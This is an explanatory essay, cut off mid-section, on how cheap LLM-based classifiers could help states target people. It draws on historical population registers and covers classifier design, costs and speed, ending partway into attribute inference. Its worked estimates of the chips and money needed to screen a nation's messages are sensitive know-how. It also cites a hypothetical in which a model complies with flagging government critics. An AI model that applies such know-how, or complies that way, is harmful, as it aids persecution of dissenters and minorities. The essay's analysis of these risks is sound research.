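# Cheap general-purpose classifiers and targeted oppression: how sorting people by machine is misused, and what could prevent it

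## What is classification infrastructure, and how was it used before machine learning?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a message, a face or a record, and returns a label or a score. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, and banks use them to spot payments from stolen cards. Classifiers can also pick out the members of a minority, the critics of a government or the people at a protest. For most of the history of computing, a new category needed a new system. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now serve as general-purpose classifiers because a user can change the category by describing it in words or giving a few examples. This could make it easier for states to pick out the people they want to punish.

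States classified people long before machines could read. The older cases are well documented, and they help separate what a classifier does from what the people and institutions around it do.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Suppose an office receives 1,000 letters in a month, and 100 of them are complaints. The base rate, which is how common the sought trait is in the population being searched, is 10%. A program reads each letter and scores it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for letters that look more like complaints. Somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which the program flags a letter, and this office chooses 0.5. The results for the month are as follows.

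| | Flagged | Passed over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other letters | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The 40 ordinary letters that the program flagged are false positives, and the 20 complaints that it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of true cases that the program flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The office could also say that its program is 94% accurate, since 940 letters got the right label. But a program that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate while finding no complaints.

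Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the office raises it to 0.8, the program might flag only 70 letters, of which 63 are complaints. Precision rises to 90% and recall falls to 63%. The office has chosen, using the same program, to miss more complaints so that its staff waste less time on other letters. Whether that is sensible depends on what the office does with flagged letters.

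The base rate matters just as much. Suppose that next month only 10 of the 1,000 letters are complaints, and the threshold is back at 0.5. The program still catches 80% of complaints, so it finds 8. It also still flags about 4.4% of the other letters by mistake, now 44 letters. Only 15% of the 52 flagged letters are complaints, down from two-thirds with the same program and settings, because complaints have become rarer.

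Finally, latency is the delay between an input and the classifier's answer. A letter may wait up to a day for a clerk who goes through the post each morning, while a program may answer within a second. The difference hardly matters for a list that an office draws up once a year, but it matters a good deal if the answer has to arrive before a message reaches its recipient, or while a person is still standing in front of a camera.

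### From a label to a person

A flagged letter changes nothing until a clerk picks it up and replies. The same holds for people, and the term classification infrastructure covers the whole chain that sorts them. It has five parts:

- categories, such as "complaint" or "member of a banned party";
- records tied to identities, that is, to a name, an address, a number or a face;
- a sorting procedure that assigns records to categories, which may be a program, a questionnaire or a clerk with a rule book;
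- a list of the results;
- officials who act on the list.

A machine classifier takes over the sorting procedure. It does not supply the addresses or the police.

Targeted oppression is coercion aimed at people because of their group, belief, speech or associations, whatever tool is used. A tax office that uses a population register to find people who owe money also coerces them, but it does so because of their debts. The same register may be used to send pensions and vaccination notices. Oppression can also be targeted without a list, as when a mob attacks a neighbourhood whose residents everyone knows.

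*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) reviews ten cases in which officials used population data for serious human rights abuses, or tried to build data systems that invited such use. Six are from the Holocaust. Of these cases, historians most often cite the Netherlands, where all five parts are visible in unusual detail.

### The Dutch population register

Dutch municipalities kept population registers under uniform rules from 1850. Clerks recorded residents first in bound address books, later on loose family cards, and from 1938 on a separate card for each person. Residents had to report any change of address or marital status. Tammes (2009) describes the system from municipal and national archives in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden*, a study of how much registration contributed to the murder of the Jews. The registers were meant for ordinary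 administration. Seltzer and Anderson recount that in 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistical office, praised a register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and expected it to simplify municipal work and help social research. The cards also showed whether a person belonged to one of the two Jewish congregations, the Portuguese or the Netherlands Israelite.

Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940. The occupiers first wanted to extract a separate register of Jews from the existing cards, which would have required no cooperation from the Jews. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch civil servant in charge of the State Inspectorate of Population Registers, talked them out of it. He pointed out that the cards recorded membership of a congregation but not descent, and that tracing everyone's grandparents through older records would take years. He also expected the security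 police to muddle a register they did not know how to maintain. The occupiers therefore ordered Jews to register themselves, and Lentz designed the procedure.

The category came from the order of 10 January 1941, reproduced in *Regulation of the Reichskommissar concerning the obligatory registration* on the German history-education site Lernen aus der Geschichte. The order covered anyone with even one Jewish grandparent, and it counted a grandparent as Jewish if he or she had ever belonged to a Jewish religious community. In practice, this definition by descent therefore relied on records of religious membership. The order left doubtful cases to the Reich Commissioner, who headed the occupation government. People who failed to register risked up to five years in prison, according to *Rijksinspectie van de Bevolkingsregisters*, an entry in the portal of EHRI, a European network of Holocaust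 archives.

Almost everyone complied. About 160,800 people registered, and the occupiers classed some 140,000 of them as full Jews. One reason, according to Tammes, is that many people assumed officials could easily find the same facts in government files or congregation records, and that family, colleagues and neighbours knew anyway. Nobody compiled the list from the old register's cards, but their existence made avoiding registration seem pointless.

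Officials sorted people through paperwork. Each person filled in a form of 20 questions, and the mayor wrote a code in the top corner classifying the person as a full, half or quarter Jew, based mainly on the number of Jewish grandparents. Lentz's office checked the forms and sent lists of corrections to 324 of the 526 municipalities that had submitted them, and 83 of them had to add or amend a code on at least one form. Lentz also rented a Hollerith machine, which sorts and counts punched cards, to process the forms.

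The old register did supply the link to a living person at a current address. Clerks marked the population cards of those who had registered and attached tabs to make them easy to pull out, according to Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register*. Friedrich Wimmer, the SS officer responsible, valued this system because it would quickly pick up any change, such as a move to a new home. From 1941, every Dutch person aged 15 or over also had to have an identity card with a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number. Lentz had designed this card too, and it was almost impossible to forge, according to Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*. Officials later stamped a large J on the cards of Jews, so a policeman in the street could identify them as Jews without consulting a file.

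The lists for deportation followed. Staff of the Jewish Council, a body the occupiers had set up, had to type the registration forms for the Zentralstelle für jüdische Auswanderung, the German office that organised the deportations. Because people had since moved, the occupiers ordered municipalities in 1942 to supply new lists of Jewish residents with their exact addresses. Most provinces had to deliver theirs by 15 July, in alphabetical order and in five copies. Trains began to leave the Westerbork transit camp for the death camps that month. Most Jews either received a summons at the address on their card or had police come to their door. In Amsterdam the police, under a collaborating chief, used the addresses to fetch thousands of people from their homes in the evenings.

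The officials kept correcting their data after the deportations had begun. On the 1941 forms, 18,886 people classed as full Jews said they were married to a non-Jew, a status that later brought exemption from deportation. The Inspectorate thought the figure unreliable, and in September 1942 the occupiers demanded a new declaration. By the end of November only about 9,500 people had made one. Tammes suggests that without the registration and the counts, officials might not have noticed the discrepancy, and thousands more people might have qualified for exemption.

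On the evening of 27 March 1943, nine members of a group that forged identity cards attacked the Amsterdam population register to stop officials from checking the forgeries against the originals. They entered in police uniforms, overpowered the guards, heaped the files on the floor and set off explosives. Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* reports that only 15% of the data was completely lost. But the archive was out of use for a long time, and sympathetic civil servants used the confusion to slip false entries into it. An informer betrayed the group, and TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* names twelve men whom the occupiers shot for the attack.

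By the end of the Second World War, 73% of the Jews in the Netherlands were dead, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Seltzer and Anderson note that the Dutch death rate was the highest in occupied western Europe by a wide margin.

### How much did the register explain?

Many historians think the register explains much of the Dutch figure. Seltzer and Anderson call its role in the arrests important. They note that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere who lived in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and they think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration.

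Tammes tested the claim that lists were essential by comparing death rates in 21 occupied or collaborating territories, grouped by whether authorities registered Jews before deporting or killing them, did so late or only in part, or did not do so at all. In three of the four territories without registration, between 90% and 100% of the Jews died. In the fourth, Denmark, more than 90% survived. German forces and their helpers raided Jewish community offices there for names and found little, but a leaked warning and a sea crossing to neutral Sweden had much to do with the high survival rate. Across all 21 territories, each step towards less registration went with a death rate about 10.6 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.196).

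Tammes's comparison of Dutch municipalities suggests the same. All of them carried out the registration and kept the same kind of population records, yet survival rates varied widely. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 52% of Jewish residents survived in Enschede, but only 12% in Winschoten. Zeeland had the highest survival rate of any province, even though some officials there had begun to draw up lists before being ordered to. Croes concludes that registration could at most make persecution easier. He considers the hunt for Jews in hiding a likelier cause of the high Dutch death rate. The police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 hidden Jews in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium, although roughly the same number had gone into hiding in each country. Survival was also lower in towns where a larger share of the local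 police was pro-German.

These findings show that mass murder did not require a list, and that being on one did not mean certain death. They do not show that the Dutch register made no difference. Because the register was the same in every town, it cannot explain the differences between towns, and those differences cannot measure its effect. Comparing countries is also a weak test, because most of the territories without lists lay in eastern Europe, where killing squads shot people close to their homes and relied on local police and neighbours, instead of a card index, to identify the victims. Perpetrators had more need of a card index in Dutch cities, where a stranger might not know who was Jewish. Tammes himself accepts that registration seems to partly explain the high Dutch death rate, since the marked cards and current addresses made people quick to find.

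The evidence on refugees is also unsettled. Croes found that, outside Amsterdam, German Jews in the Netherlands were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews, which is hard to reconcile with Seltzer and Anderson's comparison. But he worked from the registration lists, so his data would leave out anyone who had stayed off them.

*The Cost of State-Building* (Heldring, 2025) compares German municipalities on either side of the old borders of Prussia, which had built up its local administration more than its neighbours had. It also compares towns along the route of the same deportation train. The formerly Prussian municipalities were significantly more efficient at deporting their Jews, and also better at collecting taxes and providing public services. On this account, a capable bureaucracy is dangerous under a government that persecutes people, whether or not it has a particular register.

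In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that the company's punched-card equipment was central to the genocide. The example has become standard in writing on technology and dictatorship, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) opens with it. The Dutch evidence suggests a smaller role for the machines. Lentz's rented Hollerith helped to process and count the forms, but typists and town clerks supplied the names and addresses that the deportation office used. Tammes summarises a similar disagreement among historians about the 1939 census in annexed Austria. Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth suspected that officials had used it to draw up transport lists in early 1941. Gudrun Exner and Peter Schimany doubt this, because the addresses were out of date and not yet on cards, but they accept that the census totals helped officials plan the transports.

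### Rwanda and the United States

In Rwanda, population registration helped create the ethnic categories it recorded. The Belgian colonial administration used it in the 1930s to fix people as Hutu or Tutsi, labels that Seltzer and Anderson describe as somewhat amorphous until then, in order to favour the Tutsi on pseudoscientific racial grounds. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, a paper on the risks of collecting data about race, gender and similar traits, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) argue that such categories reduce complicated social relations to a single variable. The registers and ethnic identity cards outlasted the policy behind them, remaining after Belgium switched its support to the Hutu in 1959 and Rwanda became independent in 1962. When the genocide began in April 1994, local offices were still sending monthly counts and annual lists of residents, sorted by ethnicity,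 to the capital. The killers used this information to plan and carry out the killings, though Seltzer and Anderson wrote in 2001 that nobody had yet described its role in detail.

In the United States, officials could locate Japanese Americans without a list of names by using census counts for small areas. The 1940 census had asked about race, and two days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau published the first of a series of tables on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave the army counts for individual census tracts on the West Coast. It then sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior statisticians, to San Francisco to help with the removal and internment of Japanese Americans. It also supplied maps showing how many lived on each city block, which soldiers could use to decide which streets to go to. Census law promised confidentiality,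 but the bureau's director had signalled that he was willing to disregard it even before Congress took up the wartime act that suspended it.

### Reuse and enforcement

Officials in all three countries reused records that already existed for other purposes. Dutch clerks had routinely recorded religion, and Americans had answered a census. Rwanda's register had served a racial policy from early on, but that policy favoured the people whom the register was later used to kill. Seltzer and Anderson found that the men who adapted the data in their twentieth-century cases were generally driven more by bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal than by ideology or fear, and they say this of both Lentz and Dedrick. Administrative data is also reused in newer systems. Sania and colleagues examined six AI systems in use in countries from the United States to China, and they list the diversion of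 such data to law enforcement and political punishment among the features that enabled authoritarian practices.

After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the population register. Seltzer and Anderson regard this as the ultimate safeguard, because nobody can misuse an entry that does not exist. But they add that it is hard to predict which facts a future persecutor will care about, since regimes have at times targeted groups as broad as city dwellers or people with an advanced education.

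The lists led to deaths only when someone enforced them. Bulgaria, an ally of Germany, is the clearest example. Its government registered the country's Jews, marked their houses and made them wear a star, but never carried out a plan to deport the Jews of Sofia, the capital. In Tammes's figures, Bulgaria has a death rate of 18%, the lowest of all the territories with prior registration. In Kavala, a Greek town under Bulgarian occupation, the authorities registered the Jews and deported them, and the death rate was 92%. One survivor from that zone thought the registration had been superfluous, because everyone knew who was Jewish. The contrast within Belgium was smaller, with 65% of Jews dying in Antwerp and 37% in Brussels. Historians attribute part of that gap to the Antwerp police, who were more willing to help with the arrests.

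All of these systems were also limited to sorting people by what was already on a card or what they would declare on a form. Going beyond that took the years of clerical labour that Lentz had warned about. No card recorded what a person thought of the government. To learn that, a state had to pay people to read what others wrote and listen to what they said.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described early and clearly how this might change. The paper, written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, catalogued 21 risks of a technology that few people outside the field had yet used. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that sifting mass surveillance data had once required millions of human analysts, and that AI was increasingly taking over the job. A language model could now be turned into an accurate text classifier with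 only a few training samples, and such a classifier might identify political dissent at scale, making it cheaper to find and censor dissenters. In their example, someone asks an imaginary model to flag anything in a text that is critical of the government, and the model complies. They added that people who expect to be watched begin to censor themselves, so some of the harm could occur before any official acted on a list. They labelled surveillance and censorship of this kind an "anticipated risk" that needed further analysis to establish how likely it was and under what circumstances it would become a serious concern.

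## How did classifiers become cheap, fast and general?

When Weidinger and colleagues gave their warning in 2021, most classifiers in everyday use still depended on thousands of examples labelled by hand. Labelling was slow and expensive, and people had to redo much of it when the category changed. Engineers have since found ways to avoid most of that work. They have also made the models so cheap to run that classifying every text message in a country of 50 million would cost less than a dollar per person a year at list prices.

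The designs that led to today's classifiers all do the same job, so a single harmless example can illustrate them. A hotel chain wants to find the complaints about noise in a large collection of guest reviews.

### Word lists and trained models

The simplest classifier is a list of keywords. The chain flags every review that contains "noisy", "loud" or "thin walls". The list needs no labelled examples, and any computer can run it almost instantly. But it also flags "not noisy at all" and misses "we heard every word from the couple next door". *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on moderating online platforms, says that keyword filters catch known violations efficiently but cannot cope with nuance, new contexts or small changes in wording.

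A trained model replaces the list with weights learned from examples. People mark several thousand reviews as noise complaints or not, and a training program adjusts the weights until the model's answers mostly match theirs. Older models count the words in a review and give each word a weight. Newer ones are made by taking a small language model that has already learned general patterns of language, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and training it further on the labelled reviews.

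Researchers usually compare such models by their F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). The letter-sorting program described earlier, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%, has an F1 of 73%. In *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (2025), a word-count model scored 79.7 on a dataset called DBLP, close to the 81.4 scored by RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The much larger Llama 3.1 scored 87.8.

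Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, measured the accuracy, speed and cost of three BERT-type models. In the task closest to hotel reviews, telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, the models trained on 25,000 labelled reviews and reached F1 scores of 93 to 95. They ran on a rented server with two ordinary processor cores, and the median answer took between 0.23 and 0.62 seconds. Across the study's four tasks, a million classifications cost between $5 and $33. The models are cheap to run, but each can do only the task it was trained for, so if the hotel chain wants to find complaints about breakfast, somebody has to label reviews again.

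### Text embeddings

A text embedding is a list of numbers that stands for the meaning of a text. An embedding model, trained beforehand on a great deal of writing, places texts with similar meanings close together. The guest who heard the couple next door therefore ends up near the guest who complained of thin walls, although they used different words. A linear classifier then turns the list into a score between 0 and 1:

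z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the embedding, w₁ to wₙ are weights, b is a constant, and e is about 2.718. Training finds the weights and constant that give high scores to reviews labelled as noise complaints and low scores to other reviews. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only three, (0.8, −0.1, 0.3), with weights (2, 1, −1) and b = −0.5. Then z = 1.6 − 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.7 and the score is 0.67, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 flags the review.

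The embedding model already extracts useful features from its input, so the classifier on top has few weights to learn and can be trained on fewer examples. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a content filter built this way and contrasts it with compact "guard" models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. Training a guard model often takes more than a million labelled examples.

A new category is also quick to apply. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) timed a filter of this type at 38 milliseconds per text, of which computing the embedding took 35. A hotel chain that has stored the embeddings of its old reviews can skip that step when it searches the reviews again for complaints about breakfast.

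Embeddings can also classify text without labelled examples. The program embeds a short description of each category, such as "this review complains about noise", and picks the description closest to the review. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models on 22 English datasets, giving them only descriptions of the labels. A reranker, a model built to sort search results by relevance, had the highest average F1, at 0.72. The best chatbot-style language model scored 0.67 and the best embedding model 0.62, but the embedding models offered the best balance of accuracy and speed.

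Scores depended more on the task than on the model's design. The best model scored 0.92 at telling positive from negative opinions, while none scored above 0.51 at naming emotions. Aarab left out models with more than 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so these scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest systems perform.

### Describing the category in a prompt

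With a large language model, the user can write down what to look for, without labeling examples or training a model. *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model it is a grading assistant for hotel reviews, asks for an overall score from 1 to 10 and forbids any output except the number. To look for mentions of noise instead, the user would only need to change a sentence or two.

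The model's answer can also be turned into a score. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. A program can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and apply a threshold, as with any other classifier. Valdes Gonzalez points out that commercial services often return only the chosen word or a rough substitute for its probability, which makes it harder to set a threshold.

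Trained models sometimes beat prompted ones. Valdes Gonzalez compared the BERT-type models with two prompted models, GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The prompted models did better on film reviews, with F1 scores of about 96 against 95 for the best trained model. The best trained model did better at sorting news into four topics, scoring 95 against 91 for the best prompted one. But the trained models had learned from 25,000 to 560,000 labelled examples, and newer language models may have closed the gap.

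Prompting has the advantage over training a classifier when labelled examples are scarce. *Exploring Zero-Shot App Review Classification with ChatGPT* (2025) sorted app reviews by whether users asked for new features, commented on qualities such as speed, did both or did neither. ChatGPT, given no labelled reviews, did much better than five traditional models trained on 1,410 of them. A state looking for a new kind of critic would usually have few labelled examples.

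Describing a trait to a model helps it classify text only if the text contains some sign of that trait. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) tested four prompted models on detecting fake hotel reviews. They got between 55% and 67% right, where guessing would get about half right. One of them, GPT-5 mini, missed almost two-thirds of the fakes. The writers of the fake reviews were trying to sound like guests, and the models had only the text to judge by.

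### Small models that learn from large ones

A large model may be too slow or expensive to run on every review, but it can label a sample that is then used to train a small model, a method called distillation. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price of GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, as 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. At that price, labelling 50,000 reviews of 150 tokens each, with a 300-token instruction and a one-token answer for each review, would cost about $2.30. Labelling used to delay new classifiers, but it is now one of the cheapest parts of building them. The small model copies the large one's mistakes, so somebody still has to check a sample of the labels.

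The resulting model can be tiny. *pico-type* (2026) describes a classifier with 1.5 million parameters that fits in a file of about 9 megabytes and takes about 18 milliseconds per item on an ordinary processor. Its developers trained it on templates and real data to recognise properties such as the language of a text. It classified 98% of Wikipedia articles correctly, but only 60% of samples in a test of programming languages.

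A model of that kind is fast but can only apply the categories it was trained on. CoPE, the classifier that Chakrabarti and colleagues built, is both small and general. It takes a written policy and a piece of text and returns a single token, 1 if the policy covers the text and 0 if it doesn't. To make the model use the policy, they trained it on policies that contradict one another. For example, the review "we could hear the bar until eleven" is a noise complaint under a policy that covers any noise, but not under one that covers only noise after midnight. A model that has only learned what complaints usually sound like will give the same answer both times, so it will get one wrong.

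Most of CoPE's training labels came from a tool based on GPT-4. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each policy, ran the tool with both wordings, and reviewed by hand only the texts where the two labels differed. The finished model has 9 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card.

On test sets made by Chakrabarti and colleagues, CoPE scored an F1 of 91 for hate speech and 73 for harassment, while GPT-4o scored 87 and 30. These test sets somewhat favour CoPE, because the researchers built most of them with the same labelling method as the training data. On an outside dataset of hate speech, the two models tied at 84. The method also requires policies clear enough that independent human readers almost always agree on how to apply them. "Noise after midnight" is clear enough, but "a disappointing stay" probably isn't.

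### Classifiers that reason about a policy

OpenAI released a similar tool in October 2025 that reasons through a policy before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers supply any policy they like along with the text to be classified, and the model returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI's examples are finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and screening out likely fake reviews on a review site. Traditional classifiers, OpenAI says, never receive the policy and have to infer it from labelled examples.

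Both versions are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. TechInformed reports that the smaller one, with 20 billion parameters, fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Whoever runs the model also chooses the policy, which doesn't have to be about safety.

OpenAI tested the models by applying several policies to each text and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger version got 46.3% right and GPT-5 got 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

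The reasoning takes time, though measurements differ on how much. *BabelSafe* (2026) measured an average of 13.3 seconds per text for the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta that answers without reasoning, took 0.11 seconds. But *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) measured gpt-oss-safeguard at about 0.45 seconds and a tenth of a cent per text on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip. How long the model reasons and how well the operator has set up the hardware could account for much of the difference.

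A language model is slow to write because it has to produce its output one token at a time, whereas it can process its whole input in one pass. In *RealGuard* (2026), models with 1 to 8 billion parameters needed 29 to 68 milliseconds to classify a text directly, and another 220 to 245 to write an explanation. Some newer classifiers let the user choose whether the model writes out its reasoning. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes an open model with 4 billion parameters that handles images and several languages and accepts a policy in free text. It has one mode for quick filtering and another that writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

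### Probes and cascades

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as its input. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes a text. In its simplest form, a probe uses the same formula as the linear classifier above, with activations in place of the embedding. It needs labelled examples but hardly any extra computing, because the model is already producing the activations. If the hotel chain already runs a chatbot for its guests, a probe could flag noise complaints while the chatbot prepares its reply.

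*ADTGuard* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, which checks a model's activations for signs of unsafe output while the model is still writing. It measures the added time per token by timing the same request with and without the guard. A probe requires access to the model's internals, so people who run the chatbot or have downloaded an open-weight model can use one, but ordinary customers of a commercial model cannot.

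A cascade combines designs. A cheap classifier looks at everything and passes the doubtful cases to an expensive one, so the average cost per item is

cost of cheap stage + (share passed on × cost of expensive stage)

*Gate AI* (2026) describes a security filter for language models in which about 90% of requests go no further than the stage that needs less computing. OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, then reviews that content. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches.

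The second stage of a cascade cannot recover what the first stage has discarded. If the first stage finds 95% of noise complaints, and the second recognises 90% of those that reach it, the cascade finds 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of the complaints. That is why OpenAI tunes its small first-stage classifiers for high recall, accepting more false alarms.

### What would it cost to classify a country's messages?

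If the 50 million people in a country each sent 20 messages a day, with 60 tokens in each message, they would produce a billion messages and 60 billion tokens a day. At about 5 cents per million tokens, processing a day's messages with a model would cost about $3,000.

This calculation assumes that the category is built into the model. A general-purpose model also needs an instruction. Adding a 300-token instruction to every message raises the total to 360 billion tokens and the daily bill, at the same price, to $18,000. The table repeats the calculation for three published prices: the hosted price of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, from the price-comparison page *OpenAI API pricing*; the GPT-6 Luna price that Franzen reports; and the GPT-4o price that Valdes Gonzalez recorded in January 2026.

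| Model and price per million input tokens | Messages only, per day | With instruction, per day |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, 3 cents | $1,800 | $10,800 |
| Round figure, 5 cents | $3,000 | $18,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 10 cents | $6,000 | $36,000 |
| GPT-4o, $2.50 | $150,000 | $900,000 |

A one-token answer to every message would add $500 a day for GPT-6 Luna. Including the instruction, the total comes to about $13 million a year, or 27 cents per inhabitant. Having the model write out its reasoning before each answer would cost far more. At the tenth of a cent per text measured for gpt-oss-safeguard, classifying a billion messages a day would cost $1 million a day. A cascade, in which a cheaper first stage passes on only one message in a hundred, would reduce this to $10,000 a day plus the cost of the first stage.

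A state could also run an open-weight model on its own machines. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, tested a classifier on a single AI chip at up to 50 requests a second. A billion messages a day is about 11,600 a second, so about 230 chips could keep up at that rate if people sent messages evenly around the clock. Busy hours would require more. Every request in this system begins with the same instructions, so the chip can reuse its earlier processing of them. An operator who does this avoids most of the computation the instructions would add.

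Human readers would cost far more. At five seconds a message, reading a billion messages a day would take about 174,000 eight-hour shifts. Even at $10 a shift, that would cost $1.7 million a day, and the readers would have to keep up that pace without a break.

These sums cover only the sorting procedure, one of the five parts of classification infrastructure. The state also has to collect the messages from phone companies or platforms, store them, and link each account to a person it can find. Officials have to check what the classifier flags, and police have to act on it. Checking alone could cost about as much as the classification. If the classifier flagged one message in a thousand, officials would have to check a million a day. At one minute each, that would take about 2,100 shifts, or $21,000 at the same $10 a shift.

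### How fast are prices falling?

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents just under 18 months later.

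*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the fall in price at 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

None of Epoch AI's five tests measures how well a model sorts messages, and Roodman and Bye warn against reading their numbers as exact. They also find that the price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. GPT-4o could already do much text classification well in 2024, so the slower rate may be the better guide. Even at that rate, the $36,500 daily bill for GPT-6 Luna would drop to about $7,800 within a year.

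Recent list prices have fallen faster than either rate. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% at the end of July, to 20 cents per million input tokens. Its successor launched in September at half that price. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* listed classifying customer interactions among the tasks that could now become economical to run broadly.

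Cost comparisons therefore go out of date within months. In January 2026, Valdes Gonzalez found that classifying a million short phrases cost $192 with GPT-4o and about $8 with BERT. With the same number of tokens and a one-token answer, GPT-6 Luna would also cost about $8. For the longer film reviews, Luna would cost $34, compared with $12 to $33 for the trained models. Describing a new category in words instead of training a model now costs little or nothing extra, whereas a year ago it cost many times more.

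### What does speed add?

The authorities can block a message only if the classifier finishes before the message is delivered. After that, they can delete it or punish the sender. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the same choice for online platforms, which can either check a post very quickly, which limits accuracy, or check it after publication, when people may already have seen it. They put the limit for real-time filtering at about 100 milliseconds. They say their own model takes under 200 milliseconds on an A100 GPU, so it may not meet that limit.

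The policy-following classifier in *Persona Guardrail* had a median response time of 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of its answers came within 61 milliseconds, excluding network delays. The model had a few billion parameters active at a time and answered with a single token. When Valdes Gonzalez used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over the internet, their median response times were 0.3 to 1.4 seconds.

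The slowest answers matter too, because an operator checking every message before delivery has to either hold it until the answer comes or let it through unchecked. One version of *Reflex-Guard* had a median response time of 41 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of requests took more than 325. OpenAI sometimes lets content through while Safety Reasoner is still checking it, then steps in if the check finds something unsafe.

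When a classifier blocks a message before delivery, no official has time to look at it first. The sender may not find out that it never arrived, and the recipient does not know it was sent. A wrong decision takes effect at once, and nobody can correct it unless the sender or recipient notices.

A checkpoint doesn't always need a fast classifier. A camera image of a stranger has to be classified at once, but a slow classifier can go through a person's old messages or travel records overnight, and guards can look up the result in the morning. The J on Dutch identity cards worked in much the same way, because clerks had done the sorting months earlier.

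## What can a classifier infer that a person has not disclosed, and can it be hidden?

Attribute inference means deducing a trait that someone hasn't stated from other data about them. A guest who complains about noise has stated what the hotel chain is looking for, but most people don't state their religion, politics or sexuality in their messages, and someone who fears the police has good reason not to. The Dutch officials of 1941 had to make people fill in a form, whereas a classifier can guess such traits from what people buy, like and write about other subjects.

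### How weak clues add up

Suppose an online shop wants to know which of its customers keep a garden. One customer in ten does, so the odds are 1 to 9 before the shop looks at any clues. A clue's likelihood ratio is the share of gardeners who show it divided by the share of other customers who do.

| Clue | Gardeners | Others | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the first frost | 30% | 10% | 3 |
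| Buys twine | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Follows a page about birds | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Posts early on Sundays | 45% | 30% | 1.5 |

The strongest clue, the remark about frost, raises the probability that a customer gardens from 10% to only 25%. For a customer who shows all four, the shop multiplies the ratios:

odds after = odds before × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1.5 = (1/9) × 18 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 67%. If the base rate were one in a hundred, the same four clues would raise the probability to 15%.

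The multiplication assumes that the clues are independent among gardeners and among everyone else. If the bird page posts frost warnings, its followers may mention frost whether or not they garden, and the shop would count the same evidence twice. A trained classifier can correct for some of this. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a linear classifier does much the same arithmetic, but training adjusts its weights for clues that tend to occur together.

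### Likes and posts

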